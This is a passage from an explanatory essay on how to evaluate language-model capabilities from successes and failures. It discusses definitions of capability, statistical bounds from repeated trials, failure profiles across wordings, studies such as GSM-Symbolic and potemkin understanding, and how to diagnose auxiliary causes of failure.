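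Their evaluation procedure follows from this. The evaluator puts many questions to the model under several sets of background conditions and discards every output that fails a test, chosen in advance, of whether the model was trying. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under at least one set of conditions. The procedure also distinguishes techniques that affect whether the model tries from those that affect whether it succeeds. Showing the model a few solved examples makes it more likely to try the intended task, whereas asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. Safety training mostly makes it try harmful tasks less often.

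Safety training also leads to the best-known objection. In 1968 the philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined someone so horrified by red sweets that they cannot choose to take one. They would succeed if they chose to, so the conditional is true, but they are not able to take one. Harding and Sharadin consider a model whose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet they think most people would say the training had removed the ability.

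Harding and Sharadin suggest a repair from earlier work by Matthew Mandelkern and two co-authors, which also requires that the model have some action practically available that, if tried, would typically lead to its doing X. For people, this risks being circular, since listing someone's available actions is much like listing what they can do. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin propose measuring availability by the probability of the outputs that would count as the action. Because this measure is a number, the repair seems to work better for machines than for people, and it classifies the perfectly trained model as unable to do X. That verdict covers only the model as it stands, since they treat a model with altered weights as a new model. An evaluator who worries that someone will retrain the model must therefore include retraining in the claim.

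In practice, the test of trying can hide failures. In the kiwi problem from the Apple study, a model that subtracts the five small kiwis has changed its answer because of an irrelevant remark. By Harding and Sharadin's test, it was not trying to solve the problem, so the evaluator discards the answer. Suppose an evaluator asks 1,000 questions, discards 400 answers for this reason and finds 570 of the other 600 correct. The model succeeds 95 percent of the time when it tries, but it may have answered only 57 percent of all the questions correctly. Harding and Sharadin partly anticipate this, warning that the evidence is weaker when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions. The simplest safeguard is to report the number of discarded answers next to the success rate.

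Internal evidence enters Harding and Sharadin's account mainly through the phrase "best explanation". Behavioural tests cannot distinguish two capabilities that produce the same outputs under all conditions. Some tasks may also allow no harmless rewording. In translation, for example, any change to the input changes the right answer. In such cases Harding and Sharadin would examine and intervene on the model's internal representations to find out what it is computing. They also allow an evaluator to define success partly by internal states, for instance by requiring the model to represent a certain property of the input. For an ordinary task such as addition, though, the model still has to produce the right sum. An orderly representation of the two numbers may show that a wrong answer was an attempt at adding, but on this account it cannot make up for wrong answers under every set of conditions.

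Other definitions give failures a different weight. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats a capability as a hidden quantity that predicts success when compared with a task's demands, so a failure on an easy question is much more informative than one on a hard question. The paper distinguishes capabilities from propensities, a model's systematic tendencies to behave in certain ways. Much of what Harding and Sharadin call trying would probably count as propensity. Since scores based on different definitions are not directly comparable, *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, recommends that evaluators state what a higher score is supposed to mean.

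### What repeated attempts can establish

A model can fail every attempt in a small test and still be nearly certain to succeed at least once in a large one. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1 percent, that chance is less than 10 percent with ten attempts, 63 percent with 100, and 95 percent with 300.

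The same equation gives a limit on what a clean record can prove. If a model fails with probability p, it gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still plausible at the 95 percent level. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so that rate is roughly 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. After 300 correct answers in a row, a model's failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, an evaluator would need 300,000 trials without a failure.

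The rule also works for a model that has never succeeded. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply it to mathematical problems that a model fails in all 128 attempts. The success rate is then probably below 3/128, or 2.3 percent, and they class such problems as beyond the model's capability. They count a problem as reliably solvable only if the success rate is at least one in eight.

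Wang and colleagues' own example shows why that cut-off would be unsafe for a dangerous capability. A problem has five steps, and the model gets each one right 30 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, the success rate is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 percent, which is far below the cut-off. Yet 128 attempts have about a 27 percent chance of producing at least one success, and about 1,230 attempts have a 95 percent chance. Wang and colleagues study how training makes models useful, and for that purpose such a low rate can be treated as zero. But an attacker who can make 1,230 attempts and recognise a success would probably get one. Training can also quickly lift a model above the cut-off. If it raises the success rate on each step to 70 percent, the model solves the whole problem 17 percent of the time.

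All these figures assume independent trials with a constant probability, which O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* gives as a condition of the 3/n rule. Evaluations of language models often don't meet this condition. If the software always picks the highest-scoring token, the model will normally give the same answer to the same prompt, so 300 attempts provide no more information than one. A badly worded prompt or a broken tool can also make every run fail for the same reason.

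The evaluator also needs the success rate for each problem, because an average can mislead. Suppose a model succeeds 1 percent of the time on average across a set of problems, but it solves half of them 2 percent of the time and the other half never. For a problem picked at random, 300 attempts then give about a 50 percent chance of at least one success, instead of the 95 percent they would give if every problem had a 1 percent rate. More attempts would hardly raise that chance, because 300 are almost always enough to solve any problem the model can solve.

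The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs without human help, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. The stopped run is best left out of the count because the fault was unrelated to the model.

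Twelve runs are too few for the 3/n shortcut, but the exact formula puts the upper bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's failure rate at 22 percent. That bound applies only to this network under these conditions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Such an error can help every run, so repeating the test does not correct for it. The result refutes any claim that the model cannot break into a hardened network without human help. But all 12 runs used the same network, so they are weak evidence of how often the model would succeed against real companies.

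## Measure how isolated the failure is

Reports of an AI model's failures often rest on a single example. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, mention a famous one, ChatGPT's failure to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". One wrong answer to one wording of the question refutes the claim that ChatGPT can count the letters in any word, but it doesn't show whether the model gets this word wrong every time or whether it gets most other words right.

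To find out, an evaluator needs a failure profile, which replaces the single example with failure rates across difficulty, wording and repeated attempts.

### From an anecdote to a profile

The easiest step is to send the same prompt again, perhaps 50 times, each in a new conversation. Chatbots normally choose their words with some randomness, so a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" once may get it right on all the other attempts. The evaluator then rewords the question without changing the answer, for example to "How often does r occur in strawberry?" A model that fails only on the original wording has a much narrower problem than one that fails on every wording.

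After that, the evaluator varies the difficulty, here with shorter and longer words, and tries related tasks such as spelling the word backwards. To choose these tasks, the evaluator can use the "capability slices" described in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026), which are groups of test questions that share the information the model has to work from, the type of task, the operations needed to solve it and the form the answer must take. A slice is better for diagnosing a weakness than a single question, which is too noisy, or a whole benchmark, which mixes too many skills. If the failures cluster in one slice, such as questions that must be answered with a bare number, the evaluator has a clue to the cause.

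The evaluator should also record how the example was found. A failure is probably common if it appeared on the first question someone tried, but rare if someone tried 500 questions and published the only wrong answer. Readers need to know the number of attempts to tell these cases apart.

### Jiang and Zhai's ordering test

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, carried out most of these steps on one very simple task. Their program puts a set of names in random order and writes a sentence for each pair of neighbours, such as "James is in front of Andrew". It then shuffles the sentences and asks whether the person at one end of the line is in front of the person at the other end. Half of the correct answers are yes. The same rule solves the problem for any number of names, so adding names makes it longer without requiring new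 knowledge. Jiang and Zhai repeatedly doubled the number of names from 4 to 1,024 and tested 200 orderings at each size.

For each ordering, they also made a second prompt with the same answer. It turns some of the sentences around, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffles everything again. Scoring the two prompts as a pair gives three shares, which add up to 1:

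- R, the share of pairs in which the model gets both wordings right
- D, the share in which it gets both wrong
- U, the share in which it gets exactly one right

Average accuracy is R + U/2, and the share of pairs in which the model gives the same answer twice is R + D. Two models that are both 75 percent accurate can have very different profiles. One may get both wordings right on 75 percent of pairs and both wrong on the rest, which means it can handle some orderings and not others. The other may get both right on 50 percent of pairs and exactly one right on the other 50 percent, so its success on half of the orderings depends on the wording or on luck.

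GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, had to answer yes or no immediately. With lists of four names, it got both wordings right on 97.0 percent of pairs. With 1,024 names, it answered 77.5 percent of the original prompts correctly. But among pairs where it gave a readable answer to each prompt, it got both right on only 56.8 percent, exactly one right on 32.7 percent, and neither right on 10.5 percent.

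At that size, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the reworded prompts was 68.5 percent. If its answers to the two wordings had been independent, it would have got both right on about 53 percent of pairs (0.775 × 0.685). The actual figure is only slightly higher, so a right answer to one wording was weak evidence that the model would get the other right. We couldn't have inferred this from the two accuracy scores alone, because they are compatible with any value of R from 46 to 68.5 percent.

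Some of this instability has nothing to do with wording. When Jiang and Zhai sent the original prompt twice, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer 96.4 percent of the time, averaged over all sizes, compared with 87.9 percent for two different wordings. For the smaller GPT-5-mini, the figures were 75.1 and 67.1 percent. GPT-5-mini's answers thus differed on a quarter of identical prompts, and rewording added only eight points. An evaluator who had skipped the repeats would have attributed all of the instability to wording. The problem was also not visible in GPT-5-mini's accuracy, which was 70.0 percent on the original prompts and 72.0 percent on the reworded ones, because 278 changes from right to wrong nearly cancelled 314 changes from wrong to right.

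Consistency can also mislead, because a model that favors one answer will often repeat it. With eight names, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B gave the same answer to both wordings on 75.3 percent of pairs, though its accuracy was below 60 percent. On short lists it answered yes to almost everything. A model that says yes with probability q, whatever the question, gives matching answers q² + (1 − q)² of the time, which is 82 percent when q is 0.9. Jiang and Zhai corrected for this with a score that is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Averaged over all list sizes, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.00.

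The results also depended on vocabulary. When the sentences used "left" and "right" instead of "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original prompts, averaged over sizes, fell from 93.1 to 70.9 percent, while the larger Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 81.4 to 86.2 percent. Jiang and Zhai also tried a related task, deciding whether a conclusion follows from a set of if-then rules. GPT-4.1 got both wordings right on 90.0 percent of pairs with four rules but on only 36.0 percent with 32 rules. On lists of 32 names, its accuracy had been at least 96 percent on either wording. Larger rule sets can also require longer proofs and contain more irrelevant material, so the two tasks are not matched for difficulty. Still, someone who had tested only the lists would have overestimated how well GPT-4.1 handled elementary logic.

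### More reasoning and a possible shortcut

GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, can work through a problem before answering, and the user can set how much effort it spends. The table gives its results averaged over lists of 4 to 1,024 names.

| Reasoning effort | Original wording right | Rewording right | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% |
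| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% |

With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 seems to have only a loose grasp of order. At low effort, the failure persists on the longest lists, where the model gave the same answer to both wordings on only 78.0 percent of pairs. At medium effort, it almost disappears in this range. A failure profile is therefore of little use unless it includes the effort setting.

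Jiang and Zhai also tried 2,048 names. Even at high effort, GPT-5.4 got 94.0 percent of the original prompts right but only 65.0 percent of the reworded ones. Jiang and Zhai do not attribute the drop to length alone, because these longer prompts were also reworded differently. In the shorter lists, the program turned around an unbroken run of comparisons at one end of the line, but here it chose them at random from the whole line.

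They also warn that the task allows a shortcut. The person at the front appears in only one sentence, and always as the one in front. If the question is whether Heather is in front of Michelle, and the only sentence about Heather is "Heather is in front of Charles", then Heather must be first in line and the answer is yes. A model that uses this shortcut doesn't have to link the sentences. High scores are therefore weak evidence of multi-step reasoning, and low scores may mean the model failed to find one sentence among a thousand.

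An earlier version of the test had a worse flaw, because its prompts listed the names in their true order. After further training on such prompts, Qwen3.5-9B scored at least 99 percent at every size, on both wordings. When Jiang and Zhai shuffled the list of names, it scored 62.3 and 66.1 percent, about five points better than before the training. Rewording the sentences had not revealed that the model relied on the order of the list, because the list stayed in order. An evaluator therefore has to vary every feature of the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer.

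Jiang and Zhai credit a model with the competence only if it answers every problem correctly in every wording. A person faced with 1,023 shuffled sentences would probably fail this worst-case standard too, though Jiang and Zhai report no scores for people. Their profiles are more useful than this verdict, but they are uncertain at any one size, since with 200 pairs the margin of error on the share of matching answers is about five to seven points. They calculated that if the test were repeated on new orderings, GPT-5's agreement would first fall below 85 percent at the same list length only half the time. Reporting the whole curve is therefore safer than naming a length at which the model breaks down.

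### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

The best-known study of this kind is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), which includes the kiwi problem. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school maths problems, into templates with changeable names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100.

Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions than on the originals, and a model's score varied from set to set. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Scores fell further when the problems had extra conditions, such as a phone tariff that changes twice during a call instead of once. Irrelevant remarks like the one about small kiwis caused the largest drops, more than 65 percentage points for one small model. Putting eight solved versions of the same question in the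 prompt mostly did not help. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were reproducing reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

Some of these findings need no such explanation. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* points out that scores vary by chance even when a model's ability stays the same. If a model gets each question right with probability p, the variance of its score on N questions is N × p × (1 − p). Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, averaged 82.1 percent, so its scores on sets of 100 should have a standard deviation of about 3.8 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues were surprised by a gap of around 15 points between its best and worst scores, but chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 17 points across 50 such sets.

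The critics in ICLR Blogposts also noticed that the new numbers could make the arithmetic harder. One original problem involves 62 toys, but its template draws the total from between 100 and 500. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1 percent of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6 percent with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is close to the 5.9-point drop in the model's overall score, but for a Llama model the estimated difference was only 0.8 points. The calculation covers a single template, and Mirzadeh and colleagues maintain that their numbers stayed within the range where the models' arithmetic was accurate. Still, for at least some models, arithmetic errors may explain much of what looked like a failure to reason.

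Neither objection explains the drops caused by irrelevant remarks, which took GPT-4o from 94.9 to 63.0 percent. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a March 2026 rerun of that experiment with GPT-4o and two newer Claude models. Apple had not released its questions, so a Claude model wrote 945 new remarks, of which GPT-5.5 judged only 117 to be truly irrelevant. One rejected remark was that three of a player's baskets had later counted as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could well change the total. The drop was about as large as in 2024 on the full set, but on the 117 remarks that passed it was at most two points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

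GPT-4o was part of both experiments, so ambiguous remarks may explain much of its original drop as well. But the judge was a language model, and a language model is likely to call a remark ambiguous if it misleads language models, so the filter may have removed the very cases in which models go wrong. A second judge, Claude Opus, kept 36 percent of the remarks instead of 12, and the drop on those was again close to zero. But the experiment had no human judges, and few people would subtract the small kiwis.

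Even so, the rerun weakens the argument Melanie Mitchell based on the Apple study. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that many models from 2024 were easily misled, but their results are no longer good evidence about the best current models.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

A model sometimes fails to apply a concept it has just explained correctly. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a line that did not rhyme. When asked, it said that the words did not rhyme. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tried to measure how common such failures are.

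Mancoridis and colleagues ask why a teacher can trust a handful of exam answers about haikus when there are endless possible questions. They answer that people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. A student who thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get the definition wrong and write haikus with the same mistake. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every misunderstanding that people actually have. The researchers call such a set of questions a keystone.

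More formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks each relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of texts S such that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on all of S must be f* itself. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with f* on S but differs from it elsewhere. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, a good exam result is weaker evidence of understanding for a model than for a person.

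For their main test, the researchers used definitions as keystones, asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models' definitions were correct 94.2 percent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could recognise examples, produce new ones and edit a text so that it did or did not fit the concept. The overall failure rates were 0.55 for recognising and 0.40 for both producing and editing.

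The first of these figures, 0.55, is double the models' actual error rate. Someone who guesses whether a text is an example will be wrong half of the time, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate on this task to make 1 mean chance. The models were therefore wrong about 27.5 percent of the time. They did not double the other two rates, so the models failed on 40 percent of those tasks.

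The comparison with people is the weakest part of the study. The framework relies on the assumption that a person who can define a concept can also use it, but many students can define the sunk cost fallacy and still miss it in a real story. For the psychology questions, the models had to spot biases in posts from a Reddit forum, and the researchers hired behavioural scientists to supply the correct answers. They argue that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes, but they offer selected examples rather than a human failure rate. Giving the same tasks to people who have defined the concepts correctly would fix this. Until someone does, a rate of 0.40 shows that the models' definitions were a poor guide to their use of a concept, but we can't tell whether people's definitions are a much better guide.

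The formal definition is also very strict. A single wrong answer anywhere outside the keystone makes f differ from f*, even if it is the kind of slip that linguists would attribute to performance. Mancoridis and colleagues partly address this by requiring several correct classifications, as well as a correct definition, before crediting a model with understanding. Models that met this requirement did only modestly better on further examples, which is harder to explain as a few isolated slips.

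They also checked whether each model's answers were consistent. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to classify it. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is chance, the models averaged 0.22, meaning they contradicted themselves in 11 percent of cases. GPT-4o scored 0.64, while the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03. In a further automated test, the models wrote questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded both those answers and some deliberately wrong ones. On this test o3-mini scored 0.66, slightly worse than the average of 0.62. Reasoning models thus seemed to contradict themselves less on simple examples but did no better on the automated test. The seven models in the main test date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates should not be applied to current models without a new test.

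### A broad failure

The failures described so far leave large regions where the models do well. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, found a failure that leaves hardly any. Their benchmark, ActiveVision, has 17 kinds of visual task, each with five realistic pictures. The tasks include following a tangled rope from one end to the other, counting closed loops in a pile of string and finding every patch of cloth that matches a template. The viewer has to keep looking back at the picture, because a quick description of it is not enough to answer the question.

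Three people, working without help, averaged 96.1 percent and took about half a minute per picture. GPT-5.5, the best of the six models tested, solved 9 of the 85 items (10.6 percent) and scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5, which then led most leaderboards for reasoning and coding, solved 3.5 percent. These scores are from July 2026 and may already be out of date.

With only five pictures per task, the result for each task is uncertain. By the formula for trials without a success, a model that scores zero out of five could have a success rate as high as 45 percent on that kind of task. The overall result is much more precise, since 9 successes in 85 attempts give a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 19 percent.

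More reasoning, which had nearly removed GPT-5.4's failures on the ordering task, made little difference here. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the maximum increased the cost per item almost a hundredfold, but accuracy rose only from 2.4 to 10.6 percent. On three tasks that involve following a path of at least six steps, no model completed a single path in 18 runs. The models usually went wrong within the first one or two steps, so shorter paths probably would not have helped much. On counting tasks, the models missed a larger share of the objects as the pictures became more crowded.

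The models failed less often when they could write and run their own image-processing code. Claude Fable 5 then solved 50.6 percent of the items, GPT-5.5 37.6 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 24.7 percent. The gains were largest where a program could measure and compare shapes, but none of the three models solved any loop-counting items. Anyone who claims that these models cannot do such tasks therefore needs to specify whether the models have tools.

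How broad the failure looks also depends on which other tests one compares it with. The leading models score close to the maximum on several older tests of reading charts and answering questions about pictures. ActiveVision is therefore strong evidence that they can't inspect a picture as a person does, but only weak evidence that they can't see at all.

### How people generalise from an AI's errors

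Few people who hear of a failure will see a profile of the model's results. Dreyfuss and Raux, two economists at Harvard, studied what people conclude from single answers. They first measured how many people got each of 414 school maths problems wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82 percent of the problems correctly, while people averaged 67 percent, and its success on a problem was unrelated to how hard people found it.

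In one experiment, 911 participants predicted whether ChatGPT would solve a given problem, then learned how it had done on a different one and could revise their prediction. Another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find hard. This effect was about half as strong as in predictions about a person, but accurate predictions about ChatGPT would have shown no effect. Participants also lost more confidence when ChatGPT failed an easy problem than a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem. This is sensible with people, since someone who fails an easy problem will probably fail harder ones, but it was a mistake for ChatGPT 3.5 on these problems. It might be less of a mistake for another model or subject, so an evaluator has to check whether failures on easy questions predict failures elsewhere.

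The same habit affected people's behaviour outside the laboratory. Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website, gives mostly very useful answers but sometimes answers a different question from the one the user asked. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, neither advice on where to install the seat nor advice on baby food helps, but the first is a more understandable mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents real errors by Dewey. One group saw understandable errors and the other saw strange ones, though other parents had rated the two kinds equally useless. Trust fell 75 percent more in the group that saw the strange errors, and 39 percent of that group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 percent of the other group.

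Experience did not fully correct the habit. In another experiment, participants made 60 choices between giving a maths problem to a person or to an AI, and saw the result each time. People solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 55 percent of participants had settled on that policy by the end, and 34 percent gave the AI every problem. When Dreyfuss and Raux presented the same AI as a plain black box, 73 percent settled on the best policy and 15 percent gave the AI every problem.

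## Find out why the model failed

A failure profile shows where a model goes wrong, but two models with the same profile may fail for different reasons. One may lack the competence being measured, while the other has it but gets the answer format wrong or reaches the output limit. The evaluator has to find the cause before treating the errors as evidence against the claim.

### Auxiliary factors in language models

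Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three auxiliary factors in language models: task demands, limits on computation at the time of answering, and interference between mechanisms.

A task demand is anything a test requires beyond the competence in question. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can tell that "Every child has studied" is grammatical and "Every child have studied" is not. The researcher can show the model both sentences and ask it to answer 1 or 2, depending on which is better English, or can just compare the probabilities the model gives the two sentences. Asking adds task demands, because the model also has to understand a question about language and answer with a number.

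Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared prompting with reading a model's probabilities directly. They tested three of Google's Flan-T5 models and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. Besides grammar, the tests covered predicting the last word of a sentence and choosing the more plausible of two sentences, such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". Reading the probabilities generally worked as well as prompting or better. The less a prompt resembled plain next-word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the probabilities. Hu and Levy conclude that bad answers to prompted questions cannot prove that a model lacks a grammatical rule. The prompted answers are still the relevant ones for someone who wants a proofreader, because a proofreader has to report errors.

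Unequal preparation can also create a task demand. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested clauses, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the models did as well as people or better once Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt. They also handled sentences nested more deeply than any in the human experiment. The examples might have taught the task as well as explained it, but a model that had only picked up a pattern from them would probably have failed on the deeper sentences.

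The second auxiliary factor is limited computation. A transformer does only a fixed amount of computation before it produces each token, so it cannot solve many sequential problems in one pass. Writing out intermediate steps gives it more passes. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model, Huginn-0125, that can instead repeat part of its internal computation before it answers. In one test, the model read about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and had to fill the gap in "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". With few repetitions it favoured "jars", and with more it favoured "glow sticks". Since only the amount of computation had changed, a shortage of computation explains the mistake.

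Interference occurs when a network has a mechanism that would produce the right answer, but another mechanism gets in the way. A bilingual child may fail to recall a word in one language because the word from the other comes to mind. In the standard machine example, a small network learns modular addition, and memorised answers at first obscure a general rule.

Millière and Rathkopf treat a cause of failure as auxiliary if it lies outside the parts of the system that produce its successes. A failure with an auxiliary cause does not count against the competence. They consider looking inside the model the most direct way to tell whether a cause is auxiliary, but changing the test and rerunning it can often settle the question too.

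### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

Letter counting is the most familiar failure with a proposed auxiliary cause. Text is usually split into tokens by byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary out of chunks that occur often (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). A model might receive "strawberry" as "str", "aw" and "berry", each represented by a number, and the number for "berry" doesn't indicate that it contains two r's. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the failure to a limit of perception rather than of thought.

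The comparison is apt, but tokenisation makes it hard, not impossible, for a model to learn about letters. In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues trained language models on 19 artificial tasks that isolate skills with individual characters, and found that these skills appear suddenly and late in training. Before that point, a model has not learned how its tokens are spelled. This gap is an auxiliary factor if the claim is that the model can count. But knowing how words are spelled is part of being able to count their letters, so the gap is a good reason to reject the claim that the model can count the letters in ordinary words.

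Leading chatbots now usually get the original question right. In December 2025, Dataconomy's *GPT 5.2 still counts two rs in strawberry* (2025) reported that OpenAI's newest model got it wrong, while Claude, Gemini and four other chatbots correctly answered three. But chatbots may have memorised the answer to such a famous question. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports signs that developers had trained recent models on it. In November 2025, the leading models still made mistakes on small variations of the question. Gemini, for example, answered incorrectly when "strawberry" had an extra r and the question included a distracting parenthesis. The examples came from only a few attempts, so they show the weakness was easy to find but not how common it was.

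Small open models do much worse. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested models from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families and found accuracy close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models overwhelmingly gave the same count, typically 1, whatever the word.

An evaluator can test the tokenisation explanation by separating the letters with spaces, so that each becomes its own token. If the model then counts correctly, tokenisation probably caused the error. The evaluator can also compare the model's performance on random strings and English words of the same length. Random strings split into shorter tokens, which averaged 1.89 characters in *SyntaxBench* (2026), compared with 3.17 for English. If tokenisation is the main obstacle, models should therefore do better on the random strings.

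### The robustness strategy

Grzankowski and colleagues analyse how critics argue from such failures to the absence of an ability. They imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor begins to suspect cheating, or that the student has memorised questions the tutor reuses. Applied to language models, Grzankowski and colleagues call this reasoning the robustness strategy and set it out in three steps:

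1. If a model has capability C, it should perform robustly on every type of task for which having C is enough.
2. The model fails on some task of that type.
3. We should therefore become less confident that the model has C, because C is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

The conclusion lowers confidence in the capability without ruling it out, so it is more modest than many critics' claims. The main difficulty is the phrase "is enough". Almost every test requires more than one capability, since a model must at least read the question and answer in the right form. Before using step 2, a critic therefore has to show that nothing else caused the failure.

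Grzankowski and colleagues make this point with the distinction between competence and performance. Like Chilson and Schwitzgebel, they point to people's predictable mistakes. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, without noticing that it should be Noah. Language models make a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a father dies in a crash and a surgeon says of the injured son, "I can't operate". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have kept giving this answer even in versions where the mother had died or the surgeon was explicitly a man. In both cases, a familiar question seems to trigger a learned answer too quickly. Grzankowski and colleagues concede that people may be less vulnerable to the altered riddle, so the parallel is only partial.

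Their other two objections concern the choice of test. To rule out memorisation, a critic needs new questions, but it is unclear how new they have to be. Changing the names in a story about false beliefs might not be enough, while a completely different story might be hard for other reasons. People's results also depend on how familiar a problem is. The critic also has to decide how finely to define the capability. A very fine definition of belief would include the discomfort people usually feel when evidence contradicts their beliefs, so a system without that discomfort would have no beliefs. Under a very coarse definition, even a chess computer would have them. A failure can therefore count for or against "belief" depending on the definition.

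Given these objections, the robustness strategy cannot settle a dispute by itself. Grzankowski and colleagues still accept that it can produce useful evidence. It did so in the ordering test, where shuffling the list of names exposed a shortcut.

### Telling a diagnosis from an excuse

Anyone who accepts all these objections can excuse any failure after the fact, because if neither tokenisation nor a short output limit explains an error, they can always suggest another cause. Critics of linguistics make the same complaint about appeals to memory.

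A proposed constraint counts as a diagnosis when we can use it to predict, before rerunning the model without it, which failures will disappear and which will remain. If a model gives wrong answers because it runs out of space, a longer limit should fix the answers that were cut off and leave the completed wrong answers mostly unchanged. If both groups improve equally, the extra space must be helping in some other way.

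In a small test of this kind, Yang and Hou (*Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, 2026) gave models from two Chinese developers a set of maths questions with a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. The Qwen models reached the limit without giving a final answer in 49 of 450 cases, and the DeepSeek models in 5 of 300. When Yang and Hou raised the limit to 8,192 tokens for the DeepSeek models, the models finished all five answers, three correctly and two incorrectly. The lower limit had therefore hidden three successes, but excusing all five failures would have been too generous.

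Removing a constraint shows what a model can do only if the change doesn't supply the ability being tested. A calculator prevents arithmetic slips, but a correct answer obtained with one is no evidence that the model can do arithmetic. Retraining image classifiers raised the same problem, because it showed what a network could learn rather than what it could already do. Two recent disputes about reasoning depend largely on whether the proposed changes met this condition.

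### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that language models could match or beat the average person on new analogy problems. Some of the problems used strings of letters, such as: if ABC changes to ABE, what should MNO change to? The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. Webb and colleagues took the results as evidence of a general ability to reason by analogy.

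Critics suspected that the models relied on having seen the ordinary alphabet many times. *Response* (2023) therefore gave GPT-3 and human participants a fictional alphabet that began x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z, t, n, j. In that alphabet, if "x y l" becomes "x y w", then "f z t" should become "f z j". The rule is the same as before, so a model with a general ability should still find it. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell ran similar tests, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

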